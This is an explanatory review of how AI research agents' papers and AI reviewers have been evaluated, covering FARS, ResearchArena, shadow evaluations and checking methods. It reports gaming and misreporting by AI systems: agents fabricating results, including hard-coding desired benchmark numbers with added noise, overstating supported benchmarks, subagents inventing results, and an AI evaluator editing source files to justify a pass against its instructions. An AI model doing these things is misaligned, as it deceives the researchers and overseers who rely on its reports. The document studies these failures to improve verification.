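Knowing *k* does little to narrow down *p* when *k* is small. One acceptance in three submissions is compatible, at the 95% level, with any *p* from about 1% to 91%. A single successful submission, as with Zochi, rules out only very low values of *p*.

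Manuscripts are also selected before submission, which the formula ignores. Lu and colleagues report that, to get three manuscripts, their system generated 161 ideas, made 30 attempts at experiments and produced 37 write-ups.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (above the threshold) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Mislabelled data | 25, the same pool | 6 | 7 |
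| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

Team members chose among the ideas, code and drafts at every stage. They asked whether the idea suited the workshop and was within the system's abilities, whether the code ran without errors and tested the stated hypothesis, and whether the draft had broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length.

The team rightly points out that the three papers would have existed without this filtering, along with many worse ones, and that nobody edited them. This supports the claim that the system *can* write a paper of workshop standard, but it doesn't show how often it does. The filter included a check of the code, which workshop reviewers would not normally do, so the reviewers judged the agent's work combined with careful human selection. A random choice from the 37 write-ups would have been a better test of the agent alone.

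Intology states that it submitted only one paper by Zochi because it judged this one valuable enough, but it does not say how many other papers or ideas Zochi had produced.

Developers who do give such counts report low success rates. CodeScientist, a 2025 system by Jansen and colleagues, ran hundreds of experiments and returned 19 candidate discoveries. Tang and colleagues report that only 6 survived external and internal validation. About two in three therefore failed, even though the system had already selected its best results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes trying about ten ideas for each one that worked. Human reviewers rejected some of them, and others failed to beat the existing method. The paper also cites a system that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to what its developers considered genuine innovations.

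These ratios can't be ranked against one another because beating a baseline on one benchmark is much easier than producing a scientific innovation. They do show how much a report would leave out if it covered only the successes.

### An outside test of The AI Scientist

The obvious remedy is to review everything an agent produces, including the failures. Beel and colleagues did this on a small scale with the original AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o. That system dates from 2024, so the numbers are out of date.

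Researchers asked an agent for ways to reduce the energy use of a recommender system that predicted film ratings from a small public dataset. The agent proposed ten ideas, the researchers supplied two more as examples, and the agent marked all twelve as novel. Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven became manuscripts, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. Four of the seven also had structural faults, such as missing figures or a section consisting of the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript cited five works.

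One experiment concerned e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into a fixed number of parts and tests the model on each in turn. The e-fold version is meant to use fewer parts, which saves energy but cannot improve the model's performance. The agent meant to compare values of *e* from 2 to 5, but its code kept *e* at 2 throughout and never reran ordinary cross-validation for comparison. In the results, the e-fold version appeared to perform better. A specialist might have found this suspicious from the paper alone, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

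In another manuscript, the agent called its algorithm energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, even though memory use had risen.

Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They expected reputable venues to reject all of them, though they thought a student might pass a course with one if the instructor didn't look at the code. They were still impressed that a complete paper required about $6 and three and a half hours of human work.

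Their test was limited to one dataset and one starting program, both rather simple, and a third-year Bachelor's student did the setup. The three researchers also judged the papers themselves, knowing where they came from and without using a scoring form. However, their main findings, such as whether an experiment ran or whether *e* stayed at 2, are matters of fact.

### FARS and its 282 reviews

FARS allowed the same approach on a much larger scale. Its deployment produced 166 papers in 417 hours and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Tang and colleagues then put out an open call for reviewers and selected 88 of the 583 applicants, all with reviewing experience. Of those selected, 55 delivered at least one review. Reviewers chose which papers to review, with at most three reviewers per paper. They produced 282 valid reviews of 140 papers, and the other 26 papers received none.

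In this artifact-aware review, reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output. They used the ICLR 2026 scoring scale, where 6 is the acceptance threshold, but with a more lenient rubric. Papers lost no marks for being short, and a careful refutation of a well-motivated hypothesis counted as a full contribution.

| Overall rating | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 (strong reject) | 8.2% |
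| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 31.2% |
| 6 (acceptance threshold) | 17.7% |
| 8 or 10 | none |

The mean score was 3.17 and the median was 2. Tang and colleagues describe some of the output as "occasionally strong". That seems generous, because no reviewer gave any paper more than the lowest accepting score.

They also report that 16 of the 140 papers (11.4%) had a mean rating at or above the threshold, and they rightly warn against relying on this figure. Nobody gave more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it a 6, which is much more likely with one reviewer. Fourteen of the 16 papers had only one reviewer, and just two of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers reached the threshold. A 6 was also about twice as common in reviews of single-reviewer papers (31%) as in other reviews (15%). Reviewers chose which papers to review, so the lone reviewers may have been unusually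 interested in theirs, but the data don't establish this.

For papers with several reviews, the highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 2.00 points, or one level. Tang and colleagues find this normal compared with the disagreement at leading conferences, but the ratings were bunched together, so even assigning the same 282 ratings to the papers at random would have given an average difference of only about 2.35. Reviewers of the same paper therefore agreed only slightly better than chance, as one would expect from noisy reviewing of papers that are mostly of similar quality. The finding that ratings were low overall is fairly safe, but it is much less certain which papers are the best.

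On a scale from 1 to 4, the reviewers gave presentation an average of 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. Contribution had the strongest correlation with the overall rating (0.74) and presentation the weakest (0.45), so good writing rarely made up for a paper's other weaknesses. Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the reviewers' comments into categories. Complaints about the experiments appeared in 93% of reviews, including every review that gave an overall rating of 6. The most common complaints were that the agent had tested too few datasets and that the result might not hold elsewhere. Reviewers most often praised the choice of method and the design of the experiments, and least often the novelty.

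Reviewers both praised and criticised the experiments, apparently because most were well designed but too small to establish the claim.

Reviewers also looked for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented references, fabricated results and methods that differed from the code. They formally flagged a problem in 47 reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Their comments mentioned such problems more often, in 44% of reviews, but many of these were ordinary weaknesses in experimental design.

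| Problem | Reviews mentioning it | Of these, reviews with a formal flag |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented references | 16 | 13 |

FARS has a writing stage that checks numbers against the result files, but reviewers still reported fabricated results in 21 reviews. This is a strong reason for people to check an agent's output even when the agent has already checked it.

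Flags were common among the worst-rated papers (43.5% of reviews with a rating of 0) and rare among the best (2% of reviews with a 6). Tang and colleagues take this to mean that integrity failures are concentrated in the weakest papers. But the same pattern would appear even if failures were spread evenly, because a reviewer who finds a fabricated number will naturally give a low rating. A reviewer who likes a paper may also search less thoroughly.

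The claim that the audit "reliably" caught the most serious faults is too strong, because nobody planted known errors to see how many the reviewers would find. At least 31 of the 39 flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer. Some of these papers had only one reviewer, but a paper with ratings of 6, 6 and 4 had three reviewers, and only one of them raised a concern about the artifacts. If most of the flags were correct, the 28% is best read as a lower estimate of the share of papers with problems.

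In 210 of the 282 reviews (74.5%), the reviewer reported using an LLM, mostly to polish the language or to summarise. Polishing matters little, but a summary could affect the reviewer's judgment if it left out a flaw or repeated the paper's claims uncritically. Reviewers may also have understated how much they relied on LLMs. Two of the named reviewers, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, helped develop FARS. All the reviewers knew that they were reading an agent's papers, and they did not rate human papers alongside them.

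Favouritism by developers or a lenient rubric would have raised the ratings, which makes the low scores more convincing. Prejudice against machine-written papers, however, would have lowered the ratings.

### The shadow evaluations

FARS chose its own research questions, and competent outsiders reviewed its papers. For their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and had the researchers who wrote those papers do the grading.

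The first question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, from researchers including Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model's accuracy has dropped on new data, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

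The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting, in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of API credit, GPU time, its own virtual computer and full web access. The authors helped set the budget but gave no hints about promising approaches. People intervened three times: to repair a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day limit by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

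| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful". The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which is close to circular. In the agent's own results, changing the weights worked no better than a simpler existing technique once the comparison was fair.

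Nguyen's main objection to the TabPFN paper was that the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He considered the alarm that the agent proposed instead to be a copy or a fraction of earlier work. The alarm beat two established methods on artificial data. On real data its score dropped from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing), and the agent did not test the established methods on that data.

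The reviews also included some positive comments. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations. Africa was interested in a finding that a model can pick up the *style* of a misbehaving model without misbehaving. Both authors thought the agent's initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and, apart from the scaffold bug, solved the technical problems they met. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught all five cases.

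From the logs, the team identified five ways in which the research itself went wrong.

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. They answered criticism uncreatively. AI reviewers had raised many of the points that the human graders later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiment.
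3. They didn't start over. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither changed its basic approach after that.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their API credit unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it.
5. They lost track of their instructions. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

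The observations in this list are better supported than the explanations for them. The team's members disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment, or had become stuck on an early belief. The task may also have contributed, because it required a nine-page paper and did not let the agent report failure, so an agent without a good result would probably write up a bad one.

To check whether the scaffold was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold made by the model's developer, OpenAI. The experiments were again too small, and the paper again made no new contribution. This agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find and use a real dataset of the required kind,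 whereas the first agent had worked almost entirely with artificial changes. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the TabPFN authors for this run, so this assessment is the team's own.

### How much weight can two rejections bear?

Before the runs, the twelve coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would get a weak accept or better. If that estimate was right and the two papers' outcomes were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. The two rejections are therefore consistent with the forecast and don't show that agents never succeed at such questions.

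Kirgis and colleagues accept that the sample is small, but reply that in-depth grading takes days of experts' time and that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Five runs on two questions are good evidence that these agents behave this way on similar questions, but provide little evidence about other kinds of AI research, especially more incremental work, which depends less on having a new idea.

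The graders' possible bias is a harder problem. They knew that a machine had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they are coauthors of the study. Africa's review shows a little attachment to his own work when he remarks that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". He marked this as a comment he would leave out of a real review, but he was unlikely to forget it while scoring.

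The team replies that the papers were too poor for such biases to matter, and the reviews mostly support this. Flaws such as a circular measurement or a general conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts are errors whatever the reviewer's preferences. Nguyen even agreed with the agent that the signals it had tried don't work, because that matched his own experience. He would have had less reason to concede this if he merely preferred his own approach. Bias could plausibly explain the difference between a 2 and a 3, but the papers were further than that from an accept. It will become a more serious problem when agents write papers near the borderline, where a single point can determine whether a paper is accepted.

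Blind grading by specialists who did not write the original paper would help, because they have no approach of their own to defend. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and invite experts to judge the results for themselves, but they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the TabPFN question because the TabPFN paper was still unpublished when they wrote. They also point to a 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues in the natural sciences, in which outside specialists compared the agents' work with the original papers. However, those papers were already public, so an agent might have known the answer.

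The agents also may not have had a fair chance. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and the agent lost part of its working memory each time. The agents had six days, much less time than the original authors had. The team answers that the run with fewer restarts was no better, that the agents didn't use the credit they had, and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not to their number. The reply about time is persuasive, but the reply about the scaffold is less so, because the repeat with Codex covered only one question and the team put less work into adapting Codex than into adapting OpenClaw.

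The main authors acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and that this could have affected both the design and their reading of the logs. They publicly invite sceptics of their results to collaborate on further tests.

The choice of model may matter more than any of this. Even changing a setting within one model made a visible difference. Two pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without reasoning produced papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues never sent them to the graders. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to produce a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and, if they can get suitable access, Fable 5.

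## Can an AI reviewer replace the human experts?

AI reviewers already judge papers by many research agents, because they are fast enough to read everything an agent writes. The best ones find a large share of the concrete errors in a text. They are much worse at predicting which papers experts would accept, and different models can give the same paper very different scores.

### How an automated reviewer works

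An automated reviewer is an LLM judge that imitates a conference's review process. The 2026 version of the Automated Reviewer by Lu and colleagues runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. Like the 2024 version, it reads the paper and fills in a NeurIPS-style review form, which includes an overall score from 1 to 10 and a preliminary decision. It does this five times for each paper. The model then acts as an area chair and combines the five reviews into one with a final decision.

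Five passes reduce the random variation between a model's runs, but not the errors that all five share. The reviewer also reads only the manuscript, so extra passes won't reveal an experiment that never ran. For example, an automated review of "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" included the right question about how enlarging the input affected the local branch, but the answer, that the code undid the enlargement, was not in the paper.

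### The claimed match with human reviewers

Lu and colleagues validated their reviewer by comparing its decisions with ICLR's on two sets of papers. The first contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in o4-mini's training data along with the decisions. The second contained papers from 2025, after the training data ended. For comparison with human reviewers, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers.

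| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The program matches the human committee on this measure, and the team describes it as "on par with human reviewers". But the two make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that a second committee accepted, while the program accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

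The program's kind of mistake, accepting poor papers, is the more harmful one for agents' papers, because most of them are poor. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers and a conference would accept five. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 54, and only 8% of those would be among the five. A human committee would accept about 19, but only 13% of them correctly. These error rates come from papers written by humans, and the faults in agents' papers may be easier or harder to spot.

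The program's higher F1 score is not evidence that it reviews papers better than people do. F1 combines the share of acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers found, and it rises with the proportion of accepted papers in the sample, which was 44% in the 2025 set. A reviewer that accepted every paper in that set would get an F1 of 0.61, above the human committee's 0.49.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the papers came from different conferences and point out that no better data exist. They then use the reviewer to argue that their system writes better papers when it runs on newer models. The scores did rise with the models' release dates, but they are based only on the manuscripts, so they can't show whether the research improved or only the writing.

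### ResearchArena: 117 papers, reviewed three ways

In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues tested an AI reviewer on papers written by agents and then inspected the artifacts. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, from operating systems to computer vision. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or $9 each, compared with more than $1,000 for one FARS paper. The agents chose their own ideas and experiments, but short guidelines specified what to deliver at each stage and required every number to match the result files.

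For the manuscript-only review, the team used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public online tool that scores papers on ICLR's scale. They also ran it on 102 FARS papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025.

| Papers | Number | Mean score | Reviews that favour acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
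| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

Going by the mean scores, Claude Code's papers are as good as the average ICLR submission, which would score 5.42, but the tool barely distinguishes good submissions from bad ones. Its mean scores for accepted and rejected human papers differ by only 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' scores for the same papers differ by 1.52 (6.54 and 5.02). Given the spread of the tool's scores, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time.

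The human figure of 1.52 is somewhat inflated because ICLR based its decisions largely on those same scores. A fairer comparison would use new reviewers who had no part in the decision. Arbuzov and colleagues report a single-reviewer reliability of 0.19 for ICLR 2025. At that reliability, scores from three or four new reviewers would probably have separated the two groups of papers by 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is still more than twice the tool's gap.

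The tool doesn't say whether to accept or reject a paper, so Zhang and colleagues read every review and labelled it as one or the other. Claude Code's papers had a higher mean score than rejected human papers but did worse on these labels. A review's score and text can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether an agent has caught up with people.

#### Opening the artifacts

In the artifact-aware review, all three agents reviewed all 117 papers, with read-only access to the code, logs and result files. Their instructions were to check every number in the tables against the results and to look up the references. Mean scores fell from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code, from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex and from 4.24 to 3.38 for Kimi Code. The most extreme case was a Kimi Code paper on privacy. The Stanford tool gave it 5.3, about the same as a rejected human paper, while all three artifact-aware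 reviewers gave it 0, the score for trivial, wrong or fabricated work.

However, the reviewers changed as well as the information they had, and the choice of reviewer made a larger difference than the overall drop.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tool, manuscript only | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, with artifacts | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
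| Codex, with artifacts | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with artifacts | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

If Kimi Code had been the only artifact-aware reviewer, every agent's mean score would have gone up. To isolate the effect of the artifacts, the same three AI reviewers would have to review the manuscripts without them too, and Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. They also didn't put any human papers through the artifact-aware review.

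The team found that differences in severity affected scores more than favouritism did. Kimi Code fits this finding, as it scored every agent's papers generously but gave its own the lowest scores. Codex, however, was the only reviewer to prefer Codex's papers, by a full point. It may have favoured its own style or given more weight to integrity, where its papers were strongest.

The most convincing evidence comes from the human inspection, in which two of the study's authors went through each paper together and compared it with the artifacts and both sets of AI reviews.

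| Share of papers with the problem | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the artifacts | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

With 39 papers per agent, the first row corresponds to 2, 12 and 30 papers. It covers numbers that differ from the result files and settings or components that differ from the code, so it is broader than fabrication. The second row also includes real references with wrong details.

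Some papers reported plainly fabricated results. In a paper on adapting image models, Kimi Code had written the desired benchmark results into the program and generated "measurements" by adding random variation to them. In a subtler case, Claude Code claimed 87 benchmarks in a study of how compilers optimise programs, but the artifacts supported only 20. The Stanford tool gave this paper 5.6. The artifact-aware reviewers gave it an average of 5.3, although their guidelines called for rejection when a paper's numbers did not match its results. Access to the artifacts helps only if the reviewer checks the right thing and lowers the score when it finds a problem.

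Codex's low mismatch rate came partly from attempting less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and it often described its papers as pilot studies. When the team used much stronger hardware to repeat the eight topics that needed graphics processors, Codex's artifact-aware score dropped slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. Both kinds of AI reviewer gave credit for honest negative results, which the team thought human reviewers would not count as a strength.

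Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The highest artifact-aware average was 6.0, and their rubric required an 8. One paper would have passed at FARS's threshold of 6. The conclusion is probably right, but Zhang and colleagues did the inspections themselves and did not audit any human papers. Kimi Code's mismatch rates are alarming even without that comparison, but Codex's 5% is harder to interpret without knowing how often human papers differ from their code.

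### What happens when the judge changes

Scores for older systems also depend on the judge. In 2025 tests of Agent Laboratory, which used models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, automated reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human volunteers gave them 3.8. Subtracting 2.3 points from each automated score would reproduce the human scores only if the gap were the same for every paper, and the averages don't show even that the two groups ranked the papers in the same order.

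Changing the judge model can matter just as much. Several LLM judges assessed whether papers by AI-Researcher, another 2025 system, were comparable to human work on the same subjects. One judge rated 3 of the 22 papers (13.64%) as comparable, and another rated 18 (81.82%) as comparable. A developer who reported only one judge's ratings could honestly say either that most of the papers fell short of human work or that most were comparable to it.

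In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) had people check papers that an automated conference had accepted. The team turned eight prize-winning papers from ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, into research specifications and gave them to six systems, including Agent Laboratory and AI-Researcher. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which are now old. Of 48 attempts, 3 produced nothing and 8 produced papers shorter than three pages. Three AI reviewers from an online conference for AI scientists judged the other 37 and accepted 10, half of which were written by Agent Laboratory.

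Human experts, who knew the papers were machine-written, then reviewed the ten accepted papers. Their average ratings for each system were between borderline reject and reject, and every reviewer gave the one accepted paper by AI-Researcher a strong reject. Parts of its experimental section still contained placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]", which even a non-expert would notice.

The study's most quoted figure is that 59% of acceptances contained fabricated or unsupported claims. According to the results section, this is a share of the human evaluations, not of the accepted papers, and each paper had several evaluations. If one of three reviewers flagged a paper, it contributed one flagged evaluation and two unflagged ones, so the share of papers with at least one flag could be considerably higher than 59%.

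The breakdown by system also shows that experts who see only the manuscript can miss fabricated results, much as an AI reviewer can. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, only writes text and never runs an experiment, so any experimental result it reports as its own is invented. Yet human reviewers flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate of any system.

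Gaddipati and colleagues also report that the human and automated overall ratings correlated at 0.29, while their ratings for soundness (0.77) and contribution (0.84) agreed well. They suggest using AI reviewers for coarse filtering. Ten papers are too few to support much of this. The 0.29 is compatible with anything from −0.42 to 0.78, and even the 0.77 could be as low as 0.27. All ten papers had also passed the automated review, which narrows the range of scores. Nobody checked the 27 rejected papers, so the study can't show whether the filter rejected good papers.

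### A benchmark of planted errors

Conference decisions are a noisy standard, so a more direct test is to plant known errors and count how many a reviewer finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), using 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, normally with four errors per copy: one in the citations, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between methods and results. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant. They also kept a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms.

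They tested twelve AI reviewers, and the table shows ten of them. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed one explained at length what to check and how.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 61% | 64% |
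| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical, the team's own system | 71% | 77% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 41% | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1% | 2% |

In the best result, GPT-5.5 found four in five of the errors in machine-learning papers from one reading. For most systems, usually less than 10% of the complaints about the clean copies were clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were wrong more often, and among the stronger systems 30% of them were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers.

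But AI reviewers evidently range from careful checkers to ones that miss nearly every error. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews, found almost no errors even in its own field. Its size may be the cause, but the result is also a reason not to validate reviewers by how closely their reports resemble human ones. The Stanford tool, which ResearchArena relies on for its manuscript scores, missed 59% of the errors in astrophysics. It reads only the first 15 pages and may do better on machine learning.

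Access to tools also doesn't ensure that an AI reviewer uses them. With the short prompt, Claude Code only read the paper and wrote its report. With the detailed prompt, the same model with the same tools wrote and ran Python scripts to check calculations, and its detection rate in astrophysics rose from 29% to 61%. It could also have downloaded cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seems better.

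Three other language models decided whether each review had found each error. In a blinded human check of one paper, 127 of the models' 132 decisions were confirmed, and in the other five the models had credited a review with finding an error it had missed. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one paper. Another limitation is that the team built the system with the best astrophysics result.

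The larger limitation is that Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that a reader can locate in the text. They deliberately left out problems with novelty, significance and the adequacy of experiments, which were the main reasons experts rejected agents' papers. The benchmark also does not cover fabricated results that are consistent with the rest of the paper, since only the artifacts would expose them.

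### Where AI reviewers help

Even so, AI reviewers have an advantage in coverage. Skepthical takes about 24 minutes to review a typical 12-page paper, while in-depth grading takes an expert days. The three agents in ResearchArena wrote 351 reviews, covering every paper, while FARS's human reviewers left 26 papers unread. Reviewing every paper also removes the problem of developers showing only their best ones. An agent can also compare every number in a table with the result files, which few human reviewers have the patience to do.

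An AI reviewer can help find specific problems in a paper, such as a missing baseline or a total that doesn't add up, even if it disagrees with experts about the paper's overall quality, because a person can check each complaint in much less time than it takes to find it. An overall score doesn't identify anything specific to check.

AI reviewers can also raise important objections. In the shadow evaluations, they made many of the same criticisms as the human graders, before the graders had seen the papers. This is encouraging, but the experts rejected both papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have agreed with them both times. On the ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, always rejecting would have been right 65% of the time, as often as the Automated Reviewer was. Two correct rejections are also weak evidence that a reviewer can recognise bad papers, since they are compatible at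 the 95% level with a reviewer that rejects only 16% of bad papers.

The overlap in criticisms has a similar problem. Complaints about the experiments appeared in 93% of FARS's human reviews, so a program that always asked for more datasets would match the experts most of the time. To show that an AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones, researchers would also have to give it good papers and count how often it makes the same complaints about them. Agents have so far written very few papers that experts consider good, so most of the good papers would have to come from people.

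## How do you check that the agent's code produces the reported results?

You check a reported result by tracing it to a run, recomputing it from saved outputs, running the code again and reading the code. Tracing and recomputing need only the run's saved files, so they are quick enough to do for every paper an agent writes. Running the code again can take as much compute as the original experiment. Reading the code is necessary because an incorrect program can return the same wrong number every time.

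The costs below are rough and assume an ordinary machine-learning paper.

| Step | Cost | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the artifacts | Minutes, plus storage | Missing files, later changes to the record |
| 2. List the paper's numerical claims | Minutes with a language model, plus a human check | Numbers without a stated metric, dataset or setting |
| 3. Trace each claim to a run | Minutes with well-labelled files, hours without | Invented numbers, numbers from the wrong run |
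| 4. Recompute metrics from saved outputs | Usually minutes, without a GPU | Wrong formulas, wrong averages, a partial test set |
| 5. Run the code again in a clean environment | From minutes to the full cost of the experiment | Missing code, undeclared settings, results typed in by hand |
| 6. Compare within a tolerance fixed beforehand | Almost nothing, apart from extra runs | Gaps too large to be chance |
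| 7. Read the code against the described method | Under an hour for an AI agent, hours for an expert | A different algorithm, leaks, hard-coded values |

### From the paper back to the files

Freezing means copying all the artifacts, including those from abandoned runs, to read-only storage before anyone inspects them, so that every checker gets the same evidence. *VeriLoop* (2026), which compares AI auditors on 16 frozen workspaces, warns that running the agent afresh for each auditor would mix up differences between auditors with differences between runs. Read-only access also keeps checkers from altering the files. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe an AI evaluator that in early tests sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

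A paper contains many more numerical claims than its main table suggests. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, counted 639 in 15 papers by their own research agent, about 43 per paper. Their program compared each number with the log line the agent had cited for it, and 627 matched. Most of the 12 mismatches were mistakes in the list of claims, such as treating the "80GB" in a GPU description as a result, so a person should check the list.

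That program accepted differences of up to 5%, so if the log showed 81.4, any reported value from 77.3 to 85.5 would have passed. That is far too loose for a number the agent only had to copy, which should match exactly apart from rounding.

Tracing also has to establish that the number comes from the right run. Meng and colleagues tested several older research agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of its papers, The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a way of distributing language models across GPUs, but the program it submitted scored 22.79. The higher number came from an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to see what it contributes. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, require a claim to have a recorded chain of evidence and the evidence to support the claim, and the 25.39 score fails the second requirement.

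Some correct numbers don't appear in any file. If a log shows 45 successes in 60 attempts and the agent's paper gives 75%, the agent did the division itself. *VeriLoop* treats this as a gap in provenance rather than misconduct if the paper discloses the calculation and the arithmetic is right.

If the run saved its individual predictions, a checker can also recompute the accuracy with a separate script and compare it with the reported figure. This isn't possible when the result file contains only "81.4", so agents should save the predictions as well.

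### RECLAIM's auditor

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that automates the tracing and recomputing. The team gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, along with any code, data and trained models their authors had released. For each paper, the team chose one result to reproduce and set a tolerance and a GPU time limit before any agent started. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a particular set of images.

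When the agent finishes, it reports what it ran and whether it succeeded. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run, with instructions to treat that report as unverified claims.
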